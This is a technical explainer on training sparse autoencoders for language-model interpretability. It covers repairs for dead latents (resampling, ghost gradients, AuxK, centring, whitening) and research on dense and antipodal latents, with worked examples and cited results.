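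Suppose the draw for latent B in the worked example picks the malware token $(7, 2)$. B's new decoder direction is $(0.96, 0.27)$, its encoder weights have length 0.13, and its pre-activation on that token rises from −4.2 to 0.97. But B also fires, at 0.12, on a harmless token such as $(0.4, 2)$, because every token has a positive $x_2$ and the toy SAE subtracts nothing from its input. Bricken and colleagues subtracted a bias that started at the geometric median of the data (the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors), which removes most of what the tokens have in common.

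The method takes very little compute, since the four loss computations cover 3.3 million inputs, against 8 billion in the whole run. The window is also long. Its 12,500 steps of 8,192 inputs make about 100 million inputs, so only latents for very rare concepts risk being resampled by mistake. But resampling does nothing for a latent that dies after step 100,000, when nine tenths of the training remains.

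Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable. It worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them fresh random weights. But it also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if they resampled too often. By January 2024, Anthropic was reporting that very large SAEs could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling.

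A resampling routine written for ReLU leaves the threshold of a JumpReLU-style latent unchanged. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) report problems with this in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs whose latents can be positive or negative, with a learned threshold for each sign, and resampled dead latents every 12,500 steps. Resampling worked at five of the six places in language models where they tried it. At the sixth, in the middle of the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, reconstruction collapsed in many runs. In the worst run, the share of variance explained was −4.3, where always predicting the average would score zero.

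In the runs where the researchers could time the collapse precisely, it began within a few steps of when the thresholds started to train. They then did 12 more runs without threshold resets, varying the warm-up period and loss weights, and all 12 collapsed. No run that reset the thresholds of resampled latents collapsed, although reconstruction got markedly worse in 4 of 16 shorter runs with the wider dictionary. Wieciech and colleagues did not test every combination of width, starting threshold and resets, so the resets may not be the whole explanation. They are still a sensible precaution, because they left reconstruction unchanged on a stable site.

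### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton at Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a replacement for overwriting dead latents. The method runs the SAE a second time with only the dead latents and trains them to predict the error left by the live ones. In this version, a latent counts as dead after 2 million tokens without activating.

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of dead latents and $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the ordinary reconstruction error. The second pass replaces the ReLU with an exponential:

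$$\mathbf{u} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} e^{\pi_i}\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

An exponential is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, so even a very negative pre-activation receives a gradient. The method then rescales twice:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{u}} = s\,\mathbf{u}, \quad s = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}{2\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\lVert\mathbf{r} - \tilde{\mathbf{u}}\rVert^2, \quad c = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{r} - \tilde{\mathbf{u}}\rVert^2}.$$

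The gradient computation treats the scale factors $s$ and $c$ as constants. The factor $s$ makes the dead latents' combined output half as long as the error. Because this output is always too short, the gradient tends to push the pre-activations up. The factor $c$ makes the ghost loss equal to the ordinary reconstruction loss, so only the ghost loss's gradient is informative.

For latent B, before any resampling, the token $(7, 2)$ gives $e^{-4.2} = 0.015$, and the error there is $(1, 0)$. Rescaling turns B's tiny output into $(0.3, 0.4)$. The slope of the ghost loss with respect to B's pre-activation is

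$$-2\,c\,s\,e^{\pi_B}\;\mathbf{d}_B\cdot(\mathbf{r}-\tilde{\mathbf{u}}) = -2 \times 1.54 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = -0.15,$$

which is negative, so the optimizer raises B's bias. Under the ordinary loss the slope was zero. Since $s$ cancels the smallness of the exponential, a lone dead latent gets the same push at −42 as at −4.2.

The second pass roughly doubles the computation for a dictionary of a given size, but ghost gradients can allow a smaller dictionary. If a share $p$ of an ordinary dictionary's latents are dead, a dictionary $1-p$ times the size with no dead latents has just as many live ones, and training it with ghost gradients takes about $2(1-p)$ times as much computation. This is a saving when more than half the latents would have died. Anthropic reported very few dead latents with ghost gradients, often none, and results at least as good as with resampling for the same number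 of live latents.

This favourable verdict lasted about two months, until Anthropic disclosed in February that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so that all of them received ghost gradients. Removing the bug made the training loss worse, so part of the benefit may have had nothing to do with dead latents, though Anthropic wrote that it did not understand well why and when the method helped. The gains were large on one-layer models, but first experiments on larger models showed little difference. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tried ghost gradients and found that they did worse than resampling. In March Anthropic reported that several earlier improvements no longer helped meaningfully after bug fixes and other changes to its training. It added a note to its original post on ghost gradients pointing readers to this update.

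A dead latent can result from another fault in the training setup, and a repair can look good only because that fault is still there. This makes repairs hard to compare across papers, since hardly any two groups use the same optimizer settings, starting weights and penalty schedule.

### AuxK

The AuxK loss of Gao and colleagues keeps the idea of giving the leftover error to dead latents but drops the exponential and both rescalings. Among the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, it picks the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the largest pre-activations on the current input. Call this set $\mathcal{A}$. With $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the error of the main reconstruction,

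$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \max(0, \pi_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad L = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2.$$

Gao and colleagues typically used $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$. The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation because the main pass has already computed every pre-activation.

For a selected latent with a positive pre-activation, the extra term contributes the gradients

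$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = -2\alpha\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}})\big)\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = -2\alpha\,\pi_i\,(\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}).$$

These gradients have the same form as a live latent's, but with no sparsity penalty and with the leftover error as the target. The latent learns to fire more on inputs where its direction would reduce that error, and its direction turns toward what the reconstruction is missing. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) specifies that its version treats $\mathbf{e}$ as a constant. Otherwise, the live latents could lower the auxiliary loss by making errors that the dead ones can reconstruct more easily.

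AuxK trains a dead latent to fit the error, which is not quite the same as training it to rank among the top $k$. Suppose that latent C in the worked example is dead because A and D always outrank it. On the token $(7, 2)$, A and D leave the error $(1, 2)$. C has a pre-activation of 2 and the direction $(0, 1)$, so it already supplies the missing $(0, 2)$ and its gradient from AuxK is zero. A and D still outrank it with 3 each, so C stays inactive until one of them shrinks. AuxK helps more when a latent does not fit anything yet, because it raises the latent's pre-activation on the inputs where the active latents do worst.

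By 2026 AuxK was close to standard. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) states that all the major public recipes its authors know of include this loss or an equivalent. The settings vary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* flags latents as dead after only 100 training steps without activation on GPT-2 and 1,000 on the language model Mistral. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the loss to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding their own input, and selects the auxiliary latents from the dead latents of all layers together.

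The drop in dead latents can be dramatic:

| Activations | Latents | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini text embeddings, $k = 64$ | 9,216 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| Gemini text embeddings, $k = 128$ | 9,216 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) |
| Qwen3-8B, three layers | up to 65,536 | 61%, 83% and 78% | about 0% |
| ESM3, middle layer | 8,192 | about 75% | about 25% |

The embedding figures come from *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026). To explain medical search results, Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs on embeddings, single vectors that each summarize a whole text. They had already used two of the preventive measures described below, but these were not enough to prevent dead latents. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on about 245,000 passages and 1,400 queries. This is a small sample, so some of the 2,713 latents counted as dead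 may have been working latents for rare topics. The figure of 38 is an average over three runs that differed widely, with a 95% margin of 116.

*Size Doesn't Matter* compared ordinary SAEs on Qwen3-8B with a version that ranks latents by cosine similarity to the input. With AuxK on, at least 99% of latents were alive in both designs. With AuxK off, after 50 million tokens, the new version had a smaller share of dead latents than the ordinary SAEs in all three layers (41% versus 61%, 72% versus 83%, and 28% versus 78%). A low count of dead latents under AuxK is therefore weak evidence of whether the underlying design tends to produce them.

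An SAE may also have few dead latents without any help from AuxK. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) had at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at every recorded checkpoint. They were trained with AuxK at the usual weight of 1/32, but the term switches off when no latent is dead, and it was active at only the last two of those checkpoints.

### Latents that AuxK cannot reach

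Because of the factor $\max(0, \pi_i)$, a dead latent with a negative pre-activation adds nothing to $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ and gets no gradient, just as with the original ReLU, so AuxK does nothing for latent B. This matters most in models with a large mean activation, where many latents start out with negative pre-activations on every input.

Simon and colleagues were therefore surprised that AuxK's clearest benefit in their experiments was fewer latents stuck below zero. This happens because AuxK prevents some of the new deaths that occur when live latents shrink. When a latent drops out of the top $k$ but is still positive, AuxK gives it a gradient that helps it stay positive. Latents that were negative from the start are never in that state, so they don't benefit in this way.

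This explains why the benefit depends on the outlier severity $\gamma$. At $\gamma$ between 10 and 20, the new deaths make up a large part of the latents stuck below zero, so preventing them can make the difference between full recovery and permanent loss. At about 30 and above, most of the stuck latents were never alive. In the models Simon and colleagues tested, AuxK could not bring the worst cases below 75% dead.

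One of their results fits this account less well. On artificial data with $\gamma = 40$, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to zero after about 800,000 steps, while SAEs without it had not recovered after 2 million. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the same shrinking of the winners, sped up by the gradient that AuxK gives to stuck latents. So AuxK may sometimes work even when $\gamma$ is high, but here it was much slower than a better starting point, which achieves the same result immediately.

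Giving the auxiliary path a nonzero slope for negative values would let it reach negative latents directly. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) does this with a leaky rectifier, which passes positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Without the small slope, a latent at −300 would contribute 300 units in the opposite direction, and the paper reports auxiliary reconstructions 7 to 14 times larger than the error they were meant to match, which let the auxiliary term dominate training. A synthetic test in the paper confirmed that latents that stay negative get no gradient under the plain ReLU. It is less clear how many latents the leaky version brings back in practice.

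AuxK also misses latents that fire just often enough not to count as dead. With a 10-million-token window, a latent that fires once every 9 million tokens never receives the extra gradient, even if it is useless. A related problem may explain why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still found many nearly silent latents in very sparse SAEs trained with the auxiliary loss. A version of the loss adapted to Matryoshka SAEs left fewer of these latents and produced better SAEs overall.

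### Starting with latents that help

A latent whose encoder and decoder start out unrelated tends to fade, and matching the two at the start works against this. Suppose that a latent with pre-activation $\pi$ and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one is the only one to fire on $\mathbf{x}$, with the average already subtracted. It changes the squared error by

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\pi\mathbf{d}\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 = \pi^2 - 2\pi\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

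If the encoder weights are unrelated to $\mathbf{d}$, the last term averages to zero, so firing adds $\pi^2$ to the error on average. If the encoder weights equal $\mathbf{d}$, then $\pi = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and firing reduces the error by $\pi^2$.

Transposed initialization starts the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, and the two can diverge during training. It adds no computation, and Gao and colleagues name it and AuxK as the two important ingredients that kept dead latents to 7%, or about 1.1 million, in their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The benefit depends on few latents firing at once, because latents with overlapping directions can together overshoot the input even if each would improve the reconstruction alone.

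In January 2025 Anthropic published a recipe for JumpReLU SAEs that combines transposed weights with two further measures. One sets each latent's starting bias from data. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, it takes a sample of activations and chooses the bias so that the latent fires on a share $p = 10{,}000/m$ of them. With a threshold $\theta_i$, this means

$$b_i = \theta_i - Q_{1-p}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}),$$

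where $Q_{1-p}$ is the value that $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ exceeds on a share $p$ of the sample. In a dictionary of a million latents, each starts with a firing rate of 1%. A large mean shifts $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and its quantile by the same amount, so the two cancel and no latent starts out dead. About 10,000 latents fire on every input at first, far too many to be useful, and a sparsity penalty that rises from zero over the whole of training gradually brings the number down.

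The other measure is the pre-activation loss, a small penalty on latents that do not fire:

$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\ \theta_i - \pi_i)\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert.$$

The penalty grows as a pre-activation falls further below its threshold, and the gradient pushes the pre-activation up at a constant rate. Anthropic's printed formula has the latent's output $f_i$ in place of $\pi_i$. Taken literally, the formula would act on a silent latent mainly by lowering its threshold, but the loss's name suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation. In both readings the silent latent moves toward firing, and the loss, unlike AuxK, reaches latents with pre-activations far below zero.

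The weight has to be tiny (Anthropic used $\lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$) because the loss pushes a latent that should fire once per 100,000 tokens upward on the other 99,999, while the reconstruction error adjusts it only on the token where it fires. The loss also does not distinguish a dead latent from one that is silent because its concept is absent, so too high a weight would presumably make latents for rare concepts fire on unrelated text. Anthropic called the loss extremely helpful against dead latents and thought the bias initialization was important too, but it gave no figures and said it had not extensively tested the parts of the recipe separately.

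### Subtracting the mean and evening out the variance

Mean-centring adds no computation at run time, because the SAE already subtracts a shared bias. The only change is to start that bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median as the centre by default, because it works better than the ordinary mean on some models.

Without any auxiliary loss, centring cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Bricken and colleagues used centring in 2023 and Gao and colleagues in 2024, but later Anthropic recipes dropped it, and nobody had explained when it was needed. It changes little on language models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low, so in a monitor for a language model it is mainly a precaution that adds almost no compute.

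The largest benefit was in what the latents had learned. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts from a protein database had at least one latent that detected them well, defined as an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines recall with the share of the latent's detections that are correct.

| Latents | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
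| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192. The smaller dictionary captured more even though the counting method favours large ones, which have more latents that could meet the threshold. Quadrupling the size without centring added only 12 concepts. On artificial data with known features, centring raised the average similarity between each true direction and its closest learned direction from 0.38 to 0.97.

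Centring was not enough for the DNA model Evo1, where nearly all the variance lies along four directions. Whitening deals with this by changing the activations themselves. It expresses each centred activation in terms of the directions of greatest variance, known as principal components, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,V^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

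The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and $\Lambda$ holds their variances. After whitening, the variance is equal in every direction, so no small group of latents can fill the top $k$ on every input. Whitening removed the remaining dead latents in Evo1 and in every other affected layer. Simon and colleagues recommend it when the effective number of dimensions falls below about 2% of the nominal number. A single batch is enough to estimate the effective number.

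Whitening also changes what the SAE has to reconstruct. In Evo1, the 4,092 components that held 1% of the variance before whitening account for 99.9% of the target afterwards. If those directions carry meaning, the SAE gains a great deal, but if they are mostly noise, thousands of latents will end up representing noise. Wang and colleagues' method for attention outputs avoids this because it leaves the activations unchanged and initializes the latents along the directions where the data vary most. It works well when the variance is moderately concentrated. In extreme cases, Simon and colleagues needed more aggressive settings than Wang and colleagues had tested, and it was less clear how well the method worked.

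### Alive but no more useful

A latent stops counting as dead when it fires once, whatever it fires on. The centred SAEs on ESM3 are the best evidence that fewer dead latents can mean a better dictionary, but another result on the same model shows that this doesn't always hold. Simon and colleagues also tried rescaling every activation vector to a standard size, another common preparation step. This left only about 20% of latents dead, compared with about 75% in the plain SAE, yet the rescaled SAE captured fewer biological concepts.

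Bouchacourt and Brison got no benefit from their revived latents either. AuxK revived about 2,700 latents at $k = 64$, but search quality on the medical collection used for training stayed the same. On other collections, it was lower in 3 of 10 comparisons and about the same in the other 7. The largest drop was on a set of medical science questions, where the score for ranking the first ten results fell from 39.6 to 33.1 out of 100. They left AuxK out of their main models. Search quality is an indirect test, since a latent could detect a rare condition well without affecting average rankings, and safety monitors are meant to catch rare cases. But nothing in the result suggests that the revived latents detected anything important.

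Even SAEs with equally few dead latents can differ in quality. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, the two designs trained with AuxK both had at least 99% live latents and nearly the same reconstruction error, but they differed by 14.6% on a test of how well a few latents identify known concepts. An SAE with more dead latents can even have better reconstruction. On one layer of the language model Pythia-1B, Wieciech and colleagues compared two existing designs with 32,768 latents and about 64 active at a time. One had no dead latents and explained 67% of the variance, while the other had 74% dead and explained 71%. This shows that the dead share is a poor guide to which SAE is better, but it doesn't show that dead latents are harmless, because the designs differ in other ways too.

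The number of dead latents can also rise without any real loss. Bricken and colleagues saw that longer training killed more of the ultralow-density latents, which they called de facto dead. They preferred to count latents in the higher-density, mostly interpretable part of the histogram.

In Wieciech and colleagues' design, a latent can stay alive by representing two unrelated concepts. The design lets latents take negative values and uses a dictionary half the size, which lowered the share of dead latents by 35 to 82 percentage points compared with a standard design. They hoped each latent would cover a pair of opposites, such as pressure that is too high or too low. In a blind check of 150 latents that fired in both directions, two AI judges found a coherent opposition in only 1.5% of the cases they agreed on. In 64%, the two sides were unrelated, about as often as in random pairings. A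 monitor that raises an alarm based on the magnitude of such a latent's activation would mix two unrelated concepts, so each sign needs its own label and threshold.

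## Latents that fire on almost everything

A latent can also be too active to be useful. Latent C in the worked example fires on every token, so the fact that it fires carries no information about the text.

A latent is usually called dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, but the choice of threshold can change how SAE designs compare. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents above 10% in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, an earlier design that keeps an L1 penalty. When they counted latents above 1%, the Gated SAEs sometimes had more than the JumpReLU SAEs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls latents "hyperactive" only if they fire on over 90% of tokens.

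Dense latents make up under 0.06% of the dictionary, even in the least sparse SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, but they are a much larger share of the latents active on an average token. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 0.06% is about 79. If each of these fires on at least 10% of tokens, an average token activates about eight or more of them.

A large activation mean can make some latents fire on every input before training starts. Researchers disagree about the dense latents that remain in well-trained SAEs. Some think they are artefacts that better training should remove, while others think they capture real signals in the language model that are active on most tokens.

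### Better reconstruction, worse latents

Anthropic ran into dense latents in February 2024 while trying to fix a different problem, the tendency of the L1 penalty to shrink latent values. It replaced the L1 penalty on each latent with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i),$$

whose slope is $A/\cosh^2(B f_i)$. With $A = B = 1$, the slope is 0.99 at a latent value of 0.1 and only 0.01 at a value of 3. The penalty therefore still pushes weak activations to zero but hardly shrinks strong ones.

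The new SAEs were better on the usual measures, often by a wide margin. They preserved more of the language model's performance with the same number of active latents. But their latents were much harder to interpret, which Anthropic traced to a much larger number of latents that fired frequently, the most frequent on over 10% of tokens. Trying a wide range of values for $A$ and $B$ didn't fix this, and neither did small changes to the architecture.

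Anthropic had no solid explanation for why frequently firing latents survive under a tanh penalty. The L1 penalty may keep latents from firing too often by pushing down strong activations. In the simplest version of this idea, frequent latents survive under tanh because it puts too little total downward pressure on them. If so, a strong enough tanh penalty should remove them, but it did not.

Anthropic set the tanh penalty aside but used one again in its January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs. Unlike the earlier setup, the new one learns its thresholds, increases the penalty slowly, and accounts for the length of the decoder direction in the penalty. The recipe does not include firing rates, so it is unclear whether these changes prevent dense latents or whether Anthropic had become more willing to accept them.

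### A penalty on the average ignores the extremes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation for JumpReLU SAEs in March 2025. If $\omega_i$ is the firing rate of latent $i$, the average number of active latents per token is

$$L_0 = \sum_i \omega_i.$$

A penalty on L0 depends only on the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. One latent that fires on every token adds as much to the penalty as 1,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more, training does not select against it. The same applies to TopK, which fixes the sum at $k$ but not how it is divided among the latents.

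Frequent latents also tended to be less interpretable in one test. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from example texts, then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new ones. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual values. At every sparsity level, this score fell as the firing rate rose.

An interpretability score averaged over all latents can hide dense latents that nobody can explain. In an extreme case, a few such latents could reconstruct nearly everything while a huge number of others each detected one pair of words. The average score would be excellent, although most of the activity would come from the unexplained latents. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by its firing rate.

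Their proposed repair adds a term that grows with the square of the firing rate:

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right).$$

With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 50% of tokens is penalized six times as much as under the plain L0 penalty, while one that fires on 0.1% is penalized only 1% more. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Google's open 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this penalty largely eliminated latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0, and the frequency-weighted interpretability score tended to improve.

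Smith and colleagues point out that the new penalty may only hide the problem. Leaving out $\lambda$, the penalty is 3.0 for a latent that fires on 50% of tokens. For five latents that divide those tokens equally, it is 0.2 each, or 1.0 in total. An SAE could therefore reduce the penalty by two thirds by splitting one uninterpretable latent into five. A reader commenting on the post raised a related objection, that dense latents might be axes of a multidimensional signal and that splitting them would take the SAE further from what the model represents. Smith and colleagues agreed that this was plausible.

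Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the method in its next public release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. DeepMind trained both with a secondary penalty on latents that fire frequently. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the penalty prevented such latents from forming.

### The cost of choosing the wrong sparsity

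A less targeted way to get rid of dense latents is to lower L0, the average number of latents active per input. In the sparsest SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, the share of latents firing more than 10% of the time fell close to zero. But *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed with artificial data that too low an L0 can corrupt the whole dictionary.

Two perpendicular features that often occur together illustrate the reason. When both have strength 1, the activation is $(1, 1)$. If the SAE may use only one latent, a correct latent with direction $(1, 0)$ leaves a squared error of 1, while a mixed latent along the diagonal leaves none. When the first feature appears alone, the mixed latent has an error of 0.5 and the correct one has an error of 0. The mixed latent still has a lower average error if more than a third of the first feature's appearances come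 with the second.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first built activations from five features, of which two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the others. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the shared feature. When they made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead. In a real model, for example, the latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

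The next experiment used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. Someone who compared the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would reject the correct one.

Too high an L0 also produces mixed latents, but many latents stay correct. Too low an L0 affects every latent, most of all those for frequent features. SAEs that started with too high an L0 ended up with correct latents once it was moved to the right value, but those that started with too low an L0 did not fully recover.

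In a real model nobody knows the right L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing. Most decoder directions should have almost no overlap with a given activation vector, but if latents are mixed, many will overlap with it a little. Using this measure, they estimated an L0 of about 200 to 250 for one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, close to where small sets of latents were best at identifying known concepts. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have target L0s from 10 to 150, but they are for different models, so the estimate may not apply to them.

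Anthropic's January 2025 recipe seems to make this choice easier to get right. In tests on artificial data, L0 tended to settle near the correct value across a wide range of penalty weights, as *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* also reports.

Mixing could cause both false positives and false negatives in a monitor. If the encoder weights contain the same mixture as the decoder direction, a latent labelled "malware" might fire on ordinary code, or might fail to fire on malware when the same text contains a negatively mixed topic.

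The experiments also weaken the case against dense latents by showing that a latent can be dense simply because the feature it represents is dense. Each of the five features in the small test fired on 40% of inputs, and about 40 of the 50 in the larger one fired on more than 10%. With the right L0, the SAEs recovered them all correctly.

### Pairs that point in opposite directions

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that this also happens in real language models. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a co-author, also worked on the penalty against dense latents. The team mainly studied the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using public JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer.

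Many dense latents came in antipodal pairs, meaning that two latents had nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ stands for encoder weights and $\mathbf{d}$ for decoder directions. Two exact opposites score $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$. Two exact copies would score 1 as well, but the scores near 1 came only from opposites. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs and on GPT-2.

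Latent C shows how a pair of latents can lower the L1 penalty. Suppose that $x_2$ is spread evenly between 1 and 3. Without a decoder bias, C has to supply all of $x_2$, which averages 2. If the decoder bias supplies the minimum, $(0, 1)$, C only has to add $x_2 - 1$, which averages 1. If the bias supplies the midpoint, $(0, 2)$, one latent can add $x_2 - 2$ when $x_2$ is high, and a partner with the direction $(0, -1)$ can add $2 - x_2$ when it is low. Their combined activation averages 0.5, so the L1 penalty halves again while the reconstruction stays the same. Each latent fires on half the tokens, and the two never fire together. The pair uses an extra dictionary slot, but the loss does not penalize the number of latents.

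*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a similar explanation and supports it with an exactly solvable toy model. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it uses two of them to represent a signal that varies in both directions. The pairs disappear when latents are allowed to be negative, since one latent can then cover both directions. So the SAE's design produces the pairs, even if the underlying signal comes from the language model.

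### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. They took an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 and identified the subspace of all directions that combinations of its dense latents can produce. They removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents.

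The new SAE learned almost no dense latents with dictionaries of either 16,384 or 32,768 latents, while the control still had many. This suggests that SAEs don't need a few dense latents just to reconstruct anything well, because the new SAE should then have learned replacements. Longer training did not remove dense latents, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

An earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random seeds agree on the subspace their dense latents lie in, but not on the individual dense latents. This is unusual because latents that change between seeds generally fire less often than stable ones, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

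A likely reason is that sparsity does little to fix the axes of a dense signal. Suppose two independent signals each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two antipodal pairs can represent them with an average L1 penalty of about 1.6 per token. Rotating the axes by any angle leaves the penalty at 1.6, because the new coordinates follow the same bell curves. For sparse signals, rotation raises the penalty because a token that activated one latent now activates two. But if both signals are almost always active, an SAE can learn any rotation, and most of its latents will then be mixtures of the two.

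### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted many of the dense latents into six types:

| Type | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text, which differs between texts | Middle layers |
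| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents in the last layer |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 21 latents, or 20% of dense latents, in the last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Usually one pair per layer |

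Some of these signals are dense for obvious reasons. For example, predicting when a sentence will end always requires information about roughly how far into the sentence the model is. Sun and colleagues looked for position latents by comparing the activations along each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They accepted a latent if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

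The alphabet latents raise or lower the chance of all tokens that start with a certain letter. One for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The SAE has 114 such latents in the last layer, but most are not dense because they respond to narrower groups, such as tokens that begin with "br".

Nullspace latents can affect how confident the model is. Before the model turns its last activations into predictions, it rescales them to a standard size. A large value in a direction that barely affects the predictions directly therefore shrinks everything else and makes the model less certain. The combined value of one antipodal pair closely followed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures their uncertainty. Removing the pair made the model more certain, but this effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the rescaling factor fixed. Other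 nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so the category also includes latents whose purpose is unknown.

Context-binding latents seem to track different ideas in different texts. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one latent or the other and let it continue the text. A language model then judged whether each continuation was more like earlier passages where the first latent fired or those where the second did. For the eleven most responsive pairs, it was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. The latents may work like temporary labels for whatever ideas a text is about, though they could also represent a general property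 that nobody has described.

### The ten densest units of 30 million

Anthropic had often assumed that dense latents were noise. In its April 2025 update, Chen and Batson inspected the ten densest of the 30 million latents in a cross-layer transcoder, a tool that imitates the computation of many layers of a language model. They found plausible interpretations for six. Most of these interpretations involved basic features of text, such as commas, line breaks, content words and places where a sentence might end.

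The researchers were surprised to find any interpretable dense units, since a dictionary this large has plenty of room to split them into narrower ones. They took the presence of these units as a hint that the other four may also have a role. This is weaker evidence than the retraining test, because it covers only ten units and relies on the researchers' own reading of examples.

The transcoder had no antipodal pairs. The two units with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no conflict with the SAE results. An SAE has to rebuild a signal that can go up or down, while a transcoder has to reproduce the effect of a computation, and the opposite of a useful computation may not be useful.

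### Real directions, poor labels

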